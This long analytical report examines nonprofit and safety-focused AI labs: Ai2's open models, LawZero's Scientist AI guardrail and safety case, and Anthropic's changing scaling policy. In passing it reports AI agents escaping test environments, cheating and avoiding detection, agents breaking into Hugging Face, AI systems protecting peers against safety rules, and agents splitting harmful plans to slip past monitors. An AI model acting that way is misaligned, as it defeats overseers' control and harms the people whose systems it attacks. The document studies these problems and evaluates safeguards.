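On March 12, 2026, Ai2 told its staff of about 200 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donations. He said work on Olmo would continue.

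Later that month, Microsoft hired Farhadi and several colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cited unnamed people who said that money had played a part. They said Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing its general annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour practical applications over building general-purpose models. It was reasonable to conclude from this that Ai2 would soon stop training large models from scratch. The fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that its own strategies were still under development, which did not contradict the report.

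Ai2's announcements show that it did not stop. In May it switched on a computing cluster, part of a $152 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia. In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the Olmo team's research lead, Iz Beltagy, listed "scaled pretraining" among its plans. In *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, Wiggers (2026) presented software for training models with around a trillion parameters and called it one of the core systems behind the next Olmo. On October 9, Ai2 reported that this model was in pre-training.

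Hilf said in March that all of Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded, so the fund's new preferences would mainly affect later ones. The project with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia lasts five years, which gives Ai2 some protection. Ai2 is also receiving new money for applied work. In November, Google gave it about $5 million to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026).

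The upheaval did do some damage. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Olmo's post-training, left at the start of June. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he never got another big post-training project going after Olmo 3, though colleagues had done good work that spring.

On November 30, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five much smaller models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* explains that researchers had asked for models they could study on modest hardware. The set includes 1,707 checkpoints, so a researcher can find when in training a model learned arithmetic, for example, and change the training data used just before that point.

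Pre-training the smallest of the five Olmicro models takes about a day on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, that costs just under $1,000, which a university department can afford. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. It scored 56.5 on Ai2's set of tests, almost the same as a slightly larger model from Hugging Face that had trained on more than twice as much text. None of the five comes ready to use as a chatbot, so Olmicro is more useful for research than as an alternative for the public.

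### Apertus and Comma

Ai2's models mainly address secrecy. Other public and nonprofit developers have tried to avoid different harms.

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They wanted a model that did not depend on foreign companies and that respected the wishes of people who publish online, so they left out text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. The browser maker Mozilla praises the project in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) because the Swiss used public supercomputers, released the weights, data and code, and own the result. Ai2 reports that the base version of Olmo 3 performs better than Apertus, even though the largest Apertus model has more than twice as many parameters. Ai2 chose the tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

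The nonprofit research group EleutherAI addressed copyright by training two models only on text in the public domain or under an open licence. It released the models, called Comma, in June 2025. Each has 7 billion parameters, and they did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, which was trained with a similar amount of computing power.

Llama 2 was almost two years old by then. Comma therefore shows that a developer can train a working language model without taking text from people who have reserved their rights, but not that the model would be good enough to sell in 2025. An open licence is also weaker permission than it seems, because many authors chose their licences before anyone trained chatbots on such text.

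### How many people use nonprofit models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. By March 2026, people had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models for 476 million. In the same month, Farhadi put total downloads of everything Ai2 had released at more than 33 million. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February alone, a rate that would match Ai2's total in about six days.

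Ai2 has grown since then. AI Engineer puts its total downloads, including datasets, at more than 50 million in August 2026. That is very good by the standards of Hugging Face, where about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads (Hugging Face, 2026).

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company that serves a model to a million customers may download it only once. But Lambert and Brand found the same trends in their other usage data. Lambert also had no reason to make Ai2 look small, since he still worked there when the report came out.

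Mozilla's report is more optimistic about open AI, but companies produced most of what it counts. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks for. Ai2 publishes its data, so the 16 evidently leave out models like Olmo. The 16 are open-weight products that companies had commercial reasons to release.

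Those products do take users from closed models. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. That month, DeepSeek overtook Google as the company whose models received the most requests.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. In the survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, half of the developers used both open and closed models, while 29 percent used only open ones. Open models also made it into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report* puts open models' share of global AI revenue at 4 percent.

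Open models are cheap, so the revenue figure understates their popularity. If they cost a tenth as much as closed models, they could account for 29 percent of all paid use but only 4 percent of revenue. Many people also run them on their own computers without paying any AI company.

Whatever the exact share, a switch from ChatGPT to DeepSeek doesn't replace ChatGPT with a safer alternative. DeepSeek's grade in the July 2026 AI Safety Index was far below OpenAI's. The switch may save a developer money and protect its customers' privacy if the developer runs the model itself, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate or the training data less secret.

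Mozilla's survey suggests that a nonprofit wouldn't win many users just by training a better model. Asked about problems with open models, 27 percent of developers named the cost of computing, 26 percent security or legal compliance, and 24 percent maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. Companies such as Google and OpenAI run their models for customers and provide support when something breaks. A nonprofit that wanted to replace those models would have to pay for hosting and support every year, in addition to training.

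### How close they come to the leaders

The best open-weight models are now very close to the best closed ones. Mozilla puts the gap at three points on a widely used index of AI performance, and estimates that open models can do tasks of a given length about four months after closed models. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the lag at two to five months, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In one test of web design, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Zhipu's model cost $4.40 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

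Nonprofit models are further back. Ai2's *OLMo 2* describes the largest model in that series, from early 2025, as the first fully open model to beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. Both were cheap models, and neither was OpenAI's best. Olmo 3 was competitive with Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 but trailed Qwen 3 models of similar size, which had come out seven months earlier. Ai2 had trained it on about a sixth as much text as Qwen 3, so it performed well for the amount of training text.

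At the release, Interconnects' *Olmo 3* argued that fully open models had to be competitive and could not survive by copying what others had done 6 to 12 months earlier. By June 2026, Lambert was more pessimistic. He described Olmo as "obviously" far from the frontier, even among models of its size, and thought fully open post-training methods were about as far behind as they had ever been.

He blamed how quickly other developers, open and closed, were improving their post-training. By the time a nonprofit shows that a safer method works, companies can say the demonstration applies to last year's technology.

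### What large companies have taken

The best candidate for a nonprofit method that spread is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that Ai2 published in late 2024. The method rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example by checking the solution to a maths problem, rather than when people prefer the answer. Ai2's name for the method has become standard.

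The name is better evidence that Tülu 3 influenced how researchers talk than that it influenced what companies do. OpenAI had announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step, about two months before Tülu 3 came out, so companies were probably already using similar methods. Lambert thinks Ai2 reacted too slowly to reasoning models, given that it had been doing similar work.

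Google's reproduction of Olmo 3 is easier to verify, but Google used it as a case study for training large models on its own chips, which it rents to customers. The reproduction is a real use of Ai2's work and confirms that the published recipe is complete, but it gives little evidence of how Google trains Gemini.

Microsoft hired Hajishirzi and her colleagues from Ai2 for a team that is trying to build frontier models. They presumably brought what they had learned about training models efficiently. Ai2's donors helped pay for that experience, but Microsoft can keep the team's future work private.

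Large companies have not adopted the practice that most distinguishes Ai2, which is publishing training data. None of Mozilla's 16 releases published training data in a form that met the open-source definition, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index found no general move towards openness. Companies might have disclosed less without Ai2's example, but a company that fears copyright lawsuits loses nothing by ignoring a nonprofit with few users.

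### Is an open model a safer model?

Many people who worry about dangerous AI think open models increase the danger. The argument became urgent in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports fears that open models would soon be able to do the same. Users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards, and once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't find and delete every copy.

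This also weakens the link between finding a fault and fixing it. When an auditor finds that a closed chatbot gives dangerous advice, its maker can change it for everyone the same day. Ai2 can only publish a corrected Olmo and hope that people switch.

Developers of open models reply that defenders need open models. Hugging Face said it had detected the break-in only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to help. Nvidia, which led dozens of companies in forming an alliance for open AI security tools, argued that defenders respond too slowly if they can't inspect advanced AI and run it on their own machines. Ai2 instead argues that outsiders find problems in its models that would stay hidden in closed ones.

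Hugging Face's experience is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable AI, but a weaker one for giving everyone the weights, because closed developers could instead relax refusals for approved security teams. Hugging Face and Nvidia also have a commercial interest in open models, since Hugging Face hosts them and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Ai2's claim has better support in the published research on Olmo, but it is about understanding a model's faults, and a well-understood model can still help someone do harm.

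Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban on open-weight models. He wanted the government to test all models above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. Such a test matters more for an open model, because the company cannot withdraw it if a later test goes badly, as it could with a closed one.

This objection to Olmo is weak at present, because attackers can already download stronger models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. It would become serious if Ai2 caught up. A fully open frontier model would be the best evidence that companies don't need secrecy, but attackers could also download it, and nobody could withdraw it afterward.

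### Mainly research value

Nonprofit models show little sign of displacing incumbents, and the evidence that they change what companies do is thin. They are much more useful to researchers, who don't need them to be good products. The largest of the Pythia models, which EleutherAI released in 2023, scores about as well as someone guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Pythia still became one of the most widely used model sets of its kind because researchers could watch how the models memorised text and gained new abilities.

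Ai2 estimates that up to 82 percent of the effort of training a model can go into experiments rather than the final version. Companies normally keep those experiments private, so their rivals have to repeat them. If another nonprofit could reuse all of them, it would need only the remaining 18 percent of the effort and could train five models with the effort of one. The actual saving would be smaller because a new model would need some experiments of its own, and Ai2 has an interest in a high estimate. But even half that saving would help a group with LawZero's budget a lot if it wanted to test a new design.

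Auditors also benefit from fully open models, because they can test a tool for detecting lies or copied text on a model whose training data they can read. They can then use it on a closed model with some idea of how often the tool fails. This could be a good reason for a donor to fund a fully open model if they mainly want better audits, but not if they want people to stop using ChatGPT.

For most of this work, small models are the cheaper choice. A trend line that Ai2 drew through the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, so researchers can try out an idea on a small model and estimate its effect on the test scores of a somewhat larger one. Faults may not follow the same trend. A model with 275 million parameters can't plan a break-in, so researchers who want to know why an agent planned one need an open model that is capable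 of trying.

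## Can a safer design compete with current AI?

Openness makes Olmo's faults easier to study but doesn't remove their cause, because Ai2 trains it much as companies train their chatbots. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, would change the training to build an AI without goals that could lead it to behave badly. This could prevent harms that openness can't, but only if the new system works well enough for people to use it.

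### Why current training may produce unwanted goals

In 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments, cheated on tasks and tried to avoid detection. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio suggests some possible causes. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text written by people who had goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for finishing tasks and giving answers people approve of, which often favours flattery over truth. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any task, so a system may behave as if it wanted both without being asked to.

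In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat a system as an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

### How Scientist AI would work

The central part of Scientist AI is the *Predictor*. A user gives it a statement, and it returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and the answer is 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but of what text comes next. If thousands of people repeat a false claim, the model learns that people are likely to write it.

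LawZero would start by labelling the training data, a step it calls *contextualization*. If a website says that voter registration closes on October 5, LawZero would record who published the statement and when, and leave open whether it is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements would count as facts. If many web pages claimed that the Earth is flat, the Predictor should learn more about the people who write such pages and very little about the Earth.

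Another component, the *Explainer*, generates possible explanations for each of these records. For any claim, these must include the possibility that the claim is true. For the website, another explanation might be that it copied a page from the last election. The Predictor estimates the probability of each explanation, and training adjusts it so that its estimates are consistent with the data and with one another.

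The Predictor would be trained toward a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from starting with many possible explanations and giving more weight to those that fit the evidence better. Suppose the website is equally likely to be current or outdated, and that current sites agree with the election office 95 percent of the time and outdated ones 20 percent. If the site agrees with the office, the probability that it is current is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 percent. Nobody can calculate this exactly for everything people write about, so the Predictor would learn to approximate it.

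LawZero also restricts what training can reward. It gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose the World Cup, then plays badly to make the prediction accurate. To avoid rewarding predictions that succeed this way, LawZero would train the Predictor on a fixed set of past records. Nothing that happened after the Predictor gave an answer could affect that round of training, and the developers couldn't choose between versions by checking what each had caused. LawZero calls this *consequence invariance*. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asked.

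LawZero thinks a system trained this way would have no reason to deceive. It would gain nothing by pleasing users, and it would try to explain people's goals instead of copying them. Lies would also make it less accurate, because they would conflict with the evidence or with its other answers, and training penalises both kinds of conflict. LawZero concludes that accuracy and safety improve together.

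The design is still incomplete. The Predictor has to learn what would happen if it gave a different answer from the one it would actually give, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

### The safety case

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to limit the chance that this training would accidentally produce a dangerous Predictor. The designers choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. They count a Predictor as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail that withholds its riskiest answers.

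Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the Bayesian target. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Their main theorem is that the chance of having a dangerous Predictor, at any point in training, is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

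The proof takes only a few lines. If dangerous Predictors make up no more than *C* × *R* of each group, they can't make up more than that of all the groups together. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but do not prove it, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

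They add that the example is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This caveat matters because neural networks tend to make similar mistakes in similar situations. A Predictor that underestimated the danger of slow, friendly persuasion might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one such misunderstanding were enough, the share would be 1 percent.

Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm. This is reasonable, but training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if the traits that make a Predictor fit the data well are also common among dangerous ones.

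Even a perfectly trained Predictor, which gives the Bayesian answer, will underestimate a hazard if the training data contain no sign of it. Small risks can also add up. If a guardrail lets each answer raise the odds of a disaster by 5 percent, 100 answers could multiply those odds by about 130, turning a risk of 1 in 10,000 into more than 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues leave it to the builders of a real system to check for this.

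Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, several Predictors interacting, or agents built on top of a Predictor. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer the system, and that the Predictor understands statements as people mean them. To test the claim about *R*, Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Until someone runs this test, a funder can use the safety case mainly to see what LawZero needs to measure.

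### What LawZero has tested

LawZero has not reported results from a large trained Scientist AI. The safety case is theoretical, and it specifies what contextualization should achieve but does not include a finished method. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is testing each component at increasing scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

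The one experiment on LawZero's research list used other developers' models. The researchers took Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters and disturbed their internal activity at one sentence, by switching off parts of it or adding random noise. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence they had disturbed. All the models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

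Developers have long switched off parts of a network during training, so a model that can detect this might be able to detect when it is being trained. That is a useful warning for people who audit existing models, but it doesn't show whether Scientist AI works.

Outsiders therefore have no test scores to compare with those of Claude or ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could match the abilities of a language model trained with the same data and computing power, because contextualization adds information without removing any, but they have not tested this. Except in early experiments, they would not start from an existing language model, so LawZero couldn't save money by adapting one from Alibaba or Ai2.

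### Replacing AI agents or supervising them

LawZero hopes that scientists will use Scientist AI to judge hypotheses, such as whether a drug will treat a disease. It would be quite limited as a general replacement for chatbots. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only factual questions, which would rule out help with a job application. They would exclude questions about what a person would do, because someone could otherwise get a recipe for an illegal drug by asking what an expert chemist would do.

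The other use is as a guardrail for AI agents made by other companies. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The guardrail would estimate the chance of harm if the agent went ahead and compare it with the chance if it did nothing. If the difference were too large, the guardrail would block the action.

The guardrail would screen the Predictor's own answers in the same way. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps would work, but also a 30 percent chance that telling the user this would cause harm, so the system gives no answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, from 1:99 to 3:7.

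LawZero is working on the guardrail first. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), its vice-president Catherine Saine said she hoped to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. She said LawZero might have a new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude "maybe at the end".

A guardrail complements existing AI rather than replacing it, since a company that buys one for Claude still pays Anthropic. Patriquin cites a report from the research organisation RAND that investment in trust and security encourages people to adopt AI. If so, the company may buy more of Claude. In Gebru's comparison, the guardrail is closer to a seat belt than to a train. It does little to make an unsafe system easier to abandon, which was Demski's reason for wanting alternatives.

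But a guardrail might prevent more harm than a replacement would. If it covered 20 percent of agents and prevented half their harm, it would prevent 10 percent of the total harm. A perfectly safe replacement that won 1 percent of users would prevent only 1 percent. Work on the guardrail would also help LawZero build the Predictor that a replacement would need.

A guardrail that checked every action could also help auditors, because it could record how many actions it checked and how many it blocked. Incident reports can't provide these figures. The public would benefit only if customers or regulators insisted that the figures be published.

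False alarms could make customers turn the guardrail off. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that caught 99 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 1 percent of the others would stop 99 harmful actions and almost 10,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold for blocking an action would reduce false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

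Fornasiere and colleagues compare their approach to mathematical proof, where a limited but trustworthy checker can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover. Checking an agent is harder, because the guardrail has to predict what an action will do. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that look harmless. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that includes independent verification and other controls.

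### Funding and the cost of competing

LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors. Be Giant reports the amount as $40 million, apparently in Canadian dollars. A Gates Foundation grant later raised the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to it. In an October appeal to employees of frontier labs, Bengio gave the figure as more than $200 million and said LawZero had a plan to secure billions more. The money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero had about 40 staff in July and hoped to have 100 within a year.

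This is a lot for a nonprofit, but leading labs spend billions of dollars a year on computing alone, as Ai2's board chair pointed out. At $2 billion a year, a lab would spend $200 million in about five weeks. Ai2 spent almost $150 million in 2024, and its language models still trail the leading ones.

A leading AI system costs an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so $200 million could in principle pay for one serious attempt at a large model. But if 82 percent went on experiments, the upper end of Ai2's estimate for its own models, only $36 million would be left for the final version. LawZero may need even more experiments, because nobody has yet worked out how to train a Predictor, as other developers have for ordinary language models. LawZero doesn't yet have the planned billions that would make a replacement much more plausible.

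Government money also means LawZero doesn't have to win customers immediately. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation in a programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The two governments may therefore value an AI developer of their own even if it sells little. But LawZero says it became a nonprofit partly to be "insulated from market and government pressures". If Canada and Germany pay the full amount, they will have supplied more than four fifths of the money LawZero has announced.

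### Do incidents create demand for something safer?

Customers want AI that does things, and a Predictor only makes estimates. Knowing that a bug fix has a 90 percent chance of working is useful only to someone who already has the fix. If LawZero offered the Predictor as a substitute for an agent, it would probably lose most customers to companies whose products complete the task.

The reply is that recent incidents make agents less attractive. Bengio expects agents to misbehave more severely as they become more capable, unless developers train them differently. If he is right, demand for a different kind of AI should grow. But he runs an organisation raising money to build one. Companies may also prefer a cheaper response, such as restricting which systems their agents can access.

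Patriquin reports some signs of demand. Major insurers have balked at covering losses related to AI. The market research firm Precedence Research expects sales of products for managing AI trust, risk and security to grow nearly 500 percent, to $21 billion in 2035, which implies about $3.5 billion at the start of the forecast. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, head of AI research at KPMG Canada, said the gap in trust was widening, but that people "use these systems and withhold their trust at the same time".

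Forde's remark supports the case for a guardrail much better than the case for a replacement, because it doesn't show that customers are giving up agents. A company that distrusts its agents but keeps using them has a reason to pay for supervision. Insurers could give it another by charging less for supervised agents. If a guardrail cost $60,000 a year and cut a company's annual premium by $100,000, the company would buy it even if it cared only about money.

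LawZero will also have competitors. *ZeroDrift launches three models for real-time AI compliance checks* (Gillin, 2026) reports on one company that already offers AI models for checking other AI. LawZero's best argument against them is that a guardrail made from an ordinary language model may have the same faults as the agent it supervises. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* mentions *peer preservation*, in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. A Predictor without goals should not do this, though nobody has yet tested a large one.

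LawZero could also try to meet the demand for agents directly. One component would propose actions and the Predictor would approve or block them, so the whole system could act even though the Predictor had no goals. LawZero is researching this, but the safety case doesn't cover it. Bengio and colleagues say the component proposing actions could be an untrusted agent. If LawZero used another company's agent, its product would again be a guardrail for an incumbent.

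LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate even if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. LawZero would then have influenced those companies by example, but companies are unlikely to adopt a costly new method until someone shows that it works better than their own.

LawZero could produce some of that evidence before it builds a large model. It could compare a small Predictor with an ordinary language model of the same size by giving both the same records of agents' actions, including some from the Hugging Face break-in, and counting how many harmful and harmless actions each blocked. Good results might not carry over to larger systems or to agents that try to fool the guardrail. But if the Predictor did no better than the ordinary model, LawZero would need a convincing reason to expect a larger Predictor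 to do better before spending $200 million on one.

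## Do safety-focused labs stay safer as they grow?

LawZero can put off earning money because donors and governments fund it. OpenAI and Anthropic also started as safer alternatives to the leading developers, and both ended up selling products and answering to investors. Their histories are the main evidence on whether a lab can keep a safety mission as it grows.

### Two labs founded as alternatives

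In 2015 the leading AI lab was DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. According to Astral Codex Ten, DeepMind's founders may have hoped to gather the best researchers under careful leaders so that nobody would have to race. OpenAI's founders wanted a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, but they probably started the race by creating a second lab.

Donations to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, could not pay for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made OpenAI the incumbent. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit still appoints the company's board but kept only about a quarter of the shares.

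OpenAI's safety promises changed too. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would study how to control superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company. They raised $580 million in an early funding round, mostly from people who believed in that goal. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares and help choose the company's board.

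On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), about 140 times as much as the early round. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). The early investors had chosen Anthropic for its mission, but people who buy shares on an exchange may care only about the price.

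### A lab that sells nothing

Ilya Sutskever, one of the two leaders who resigned from OpenAI's team, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence. According to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), a profile by the Chinese technology site 智东西, in July 2026 SSI had no revenue and no plans to sell AI products soon, and 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

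SSI has no customers and so no reason to rush out a product before a competitor does, but it still needs investors, who presumably expect it to earn money one day. By the summer of 2026 it had raised $7 billion. In July Nvidia agreed to invest and to give SSI access to its newest computing platform, as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported. The deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that the company might be close to showing a product.

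SSI also keeps its research secret. Voters can't use its AI, so it can't give them the wrong deadline. But outsiders can't check whether it is safer than other companies' AI, and those companies can't copy its methods.

### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders rely on other companies copying them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company reduces the risk from the whole industry as well as from its own models. The company publishes safety methods that others can use and detailed analyses of the risks, and it attracts talented people with its responsible practices.

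Amodei gives hiring as an example. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei thinks a race to the top works best when the leading company starts it, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic went further after the White House agreed voluntary commitments with AI companies in September 2026, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, included the remark in a list of nine criticisms. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei agreed Anthropic could have handled it better. In his November essay, Amodei says a company that isn't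 leading can still start a race to the top, though with less force.

The claim about research has some support. To meet its own rules on biological weapons, Anthropic developed filters that check what users ask and what Claude answers. It also built an automated system to search for ways around those filters, aiming to match or beat everything that hundreds of outside participants in its "bug bounty" programme could find. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, published by Anthropic, records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

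A lab needs access to strong models for this work, but it doesn't have to be first. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, and Goyal and colleagues used such models to test lie detectors. Anthropic's argument is therefore a stronger case for a safety-focused lab staying close to the frontier than for it trying to lead.

### What rivals copied

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, becoming the first company to publish rules that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar rules within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since done the same.

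This is better evidence of influence than any of the nonprofit model developers can offer. But Anthropic shares the credit with METR, which had helped develop the idea and pitched it to companies, and with the governments that persuaded 16 companies to promise such rules at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably made the promise easier to make, because it showed that a company with such rules could compete.

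California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish similar documents. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in California's law and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular. He also points to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Shortly afterwards, the White House agreement recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

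A lab's influence over policy can also weaken that policy. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal law that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz found it stronger than an existing bill in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that it would be better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state rules. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that lobbyists circulate a draft because they would accept it. On that view, Anthropic was willing to give up part of the California law it had helped to pass.

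### How the scaling policy changed

Anthropic described its early policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with those words. The table lists the changes that matter most to that commitment.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if it can't put the required safeguards in place |
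| 2.0 | October 2024 | It may relax safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Its security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | It drops the commitment to pause, and adds regular reports on risk and public safety goals |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of those reports |

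Anthropic's commitment to pause was never absolute. Version 1.0 had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, and version 2.0 widened it. Williams and Freund note that many people still thought the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Some earlier changes were minor. In the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic completed one set of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible. The May 2025 change to the security standard looks more concerning, because Anthropic made it in the same month the standard first took effect.

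The most revealing change concerns AI that does AI research. Under the older rules, Anthropic had to make a detailed safety argument once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. According to its log of changes, the company admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), a model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI doubles the pace of progress.

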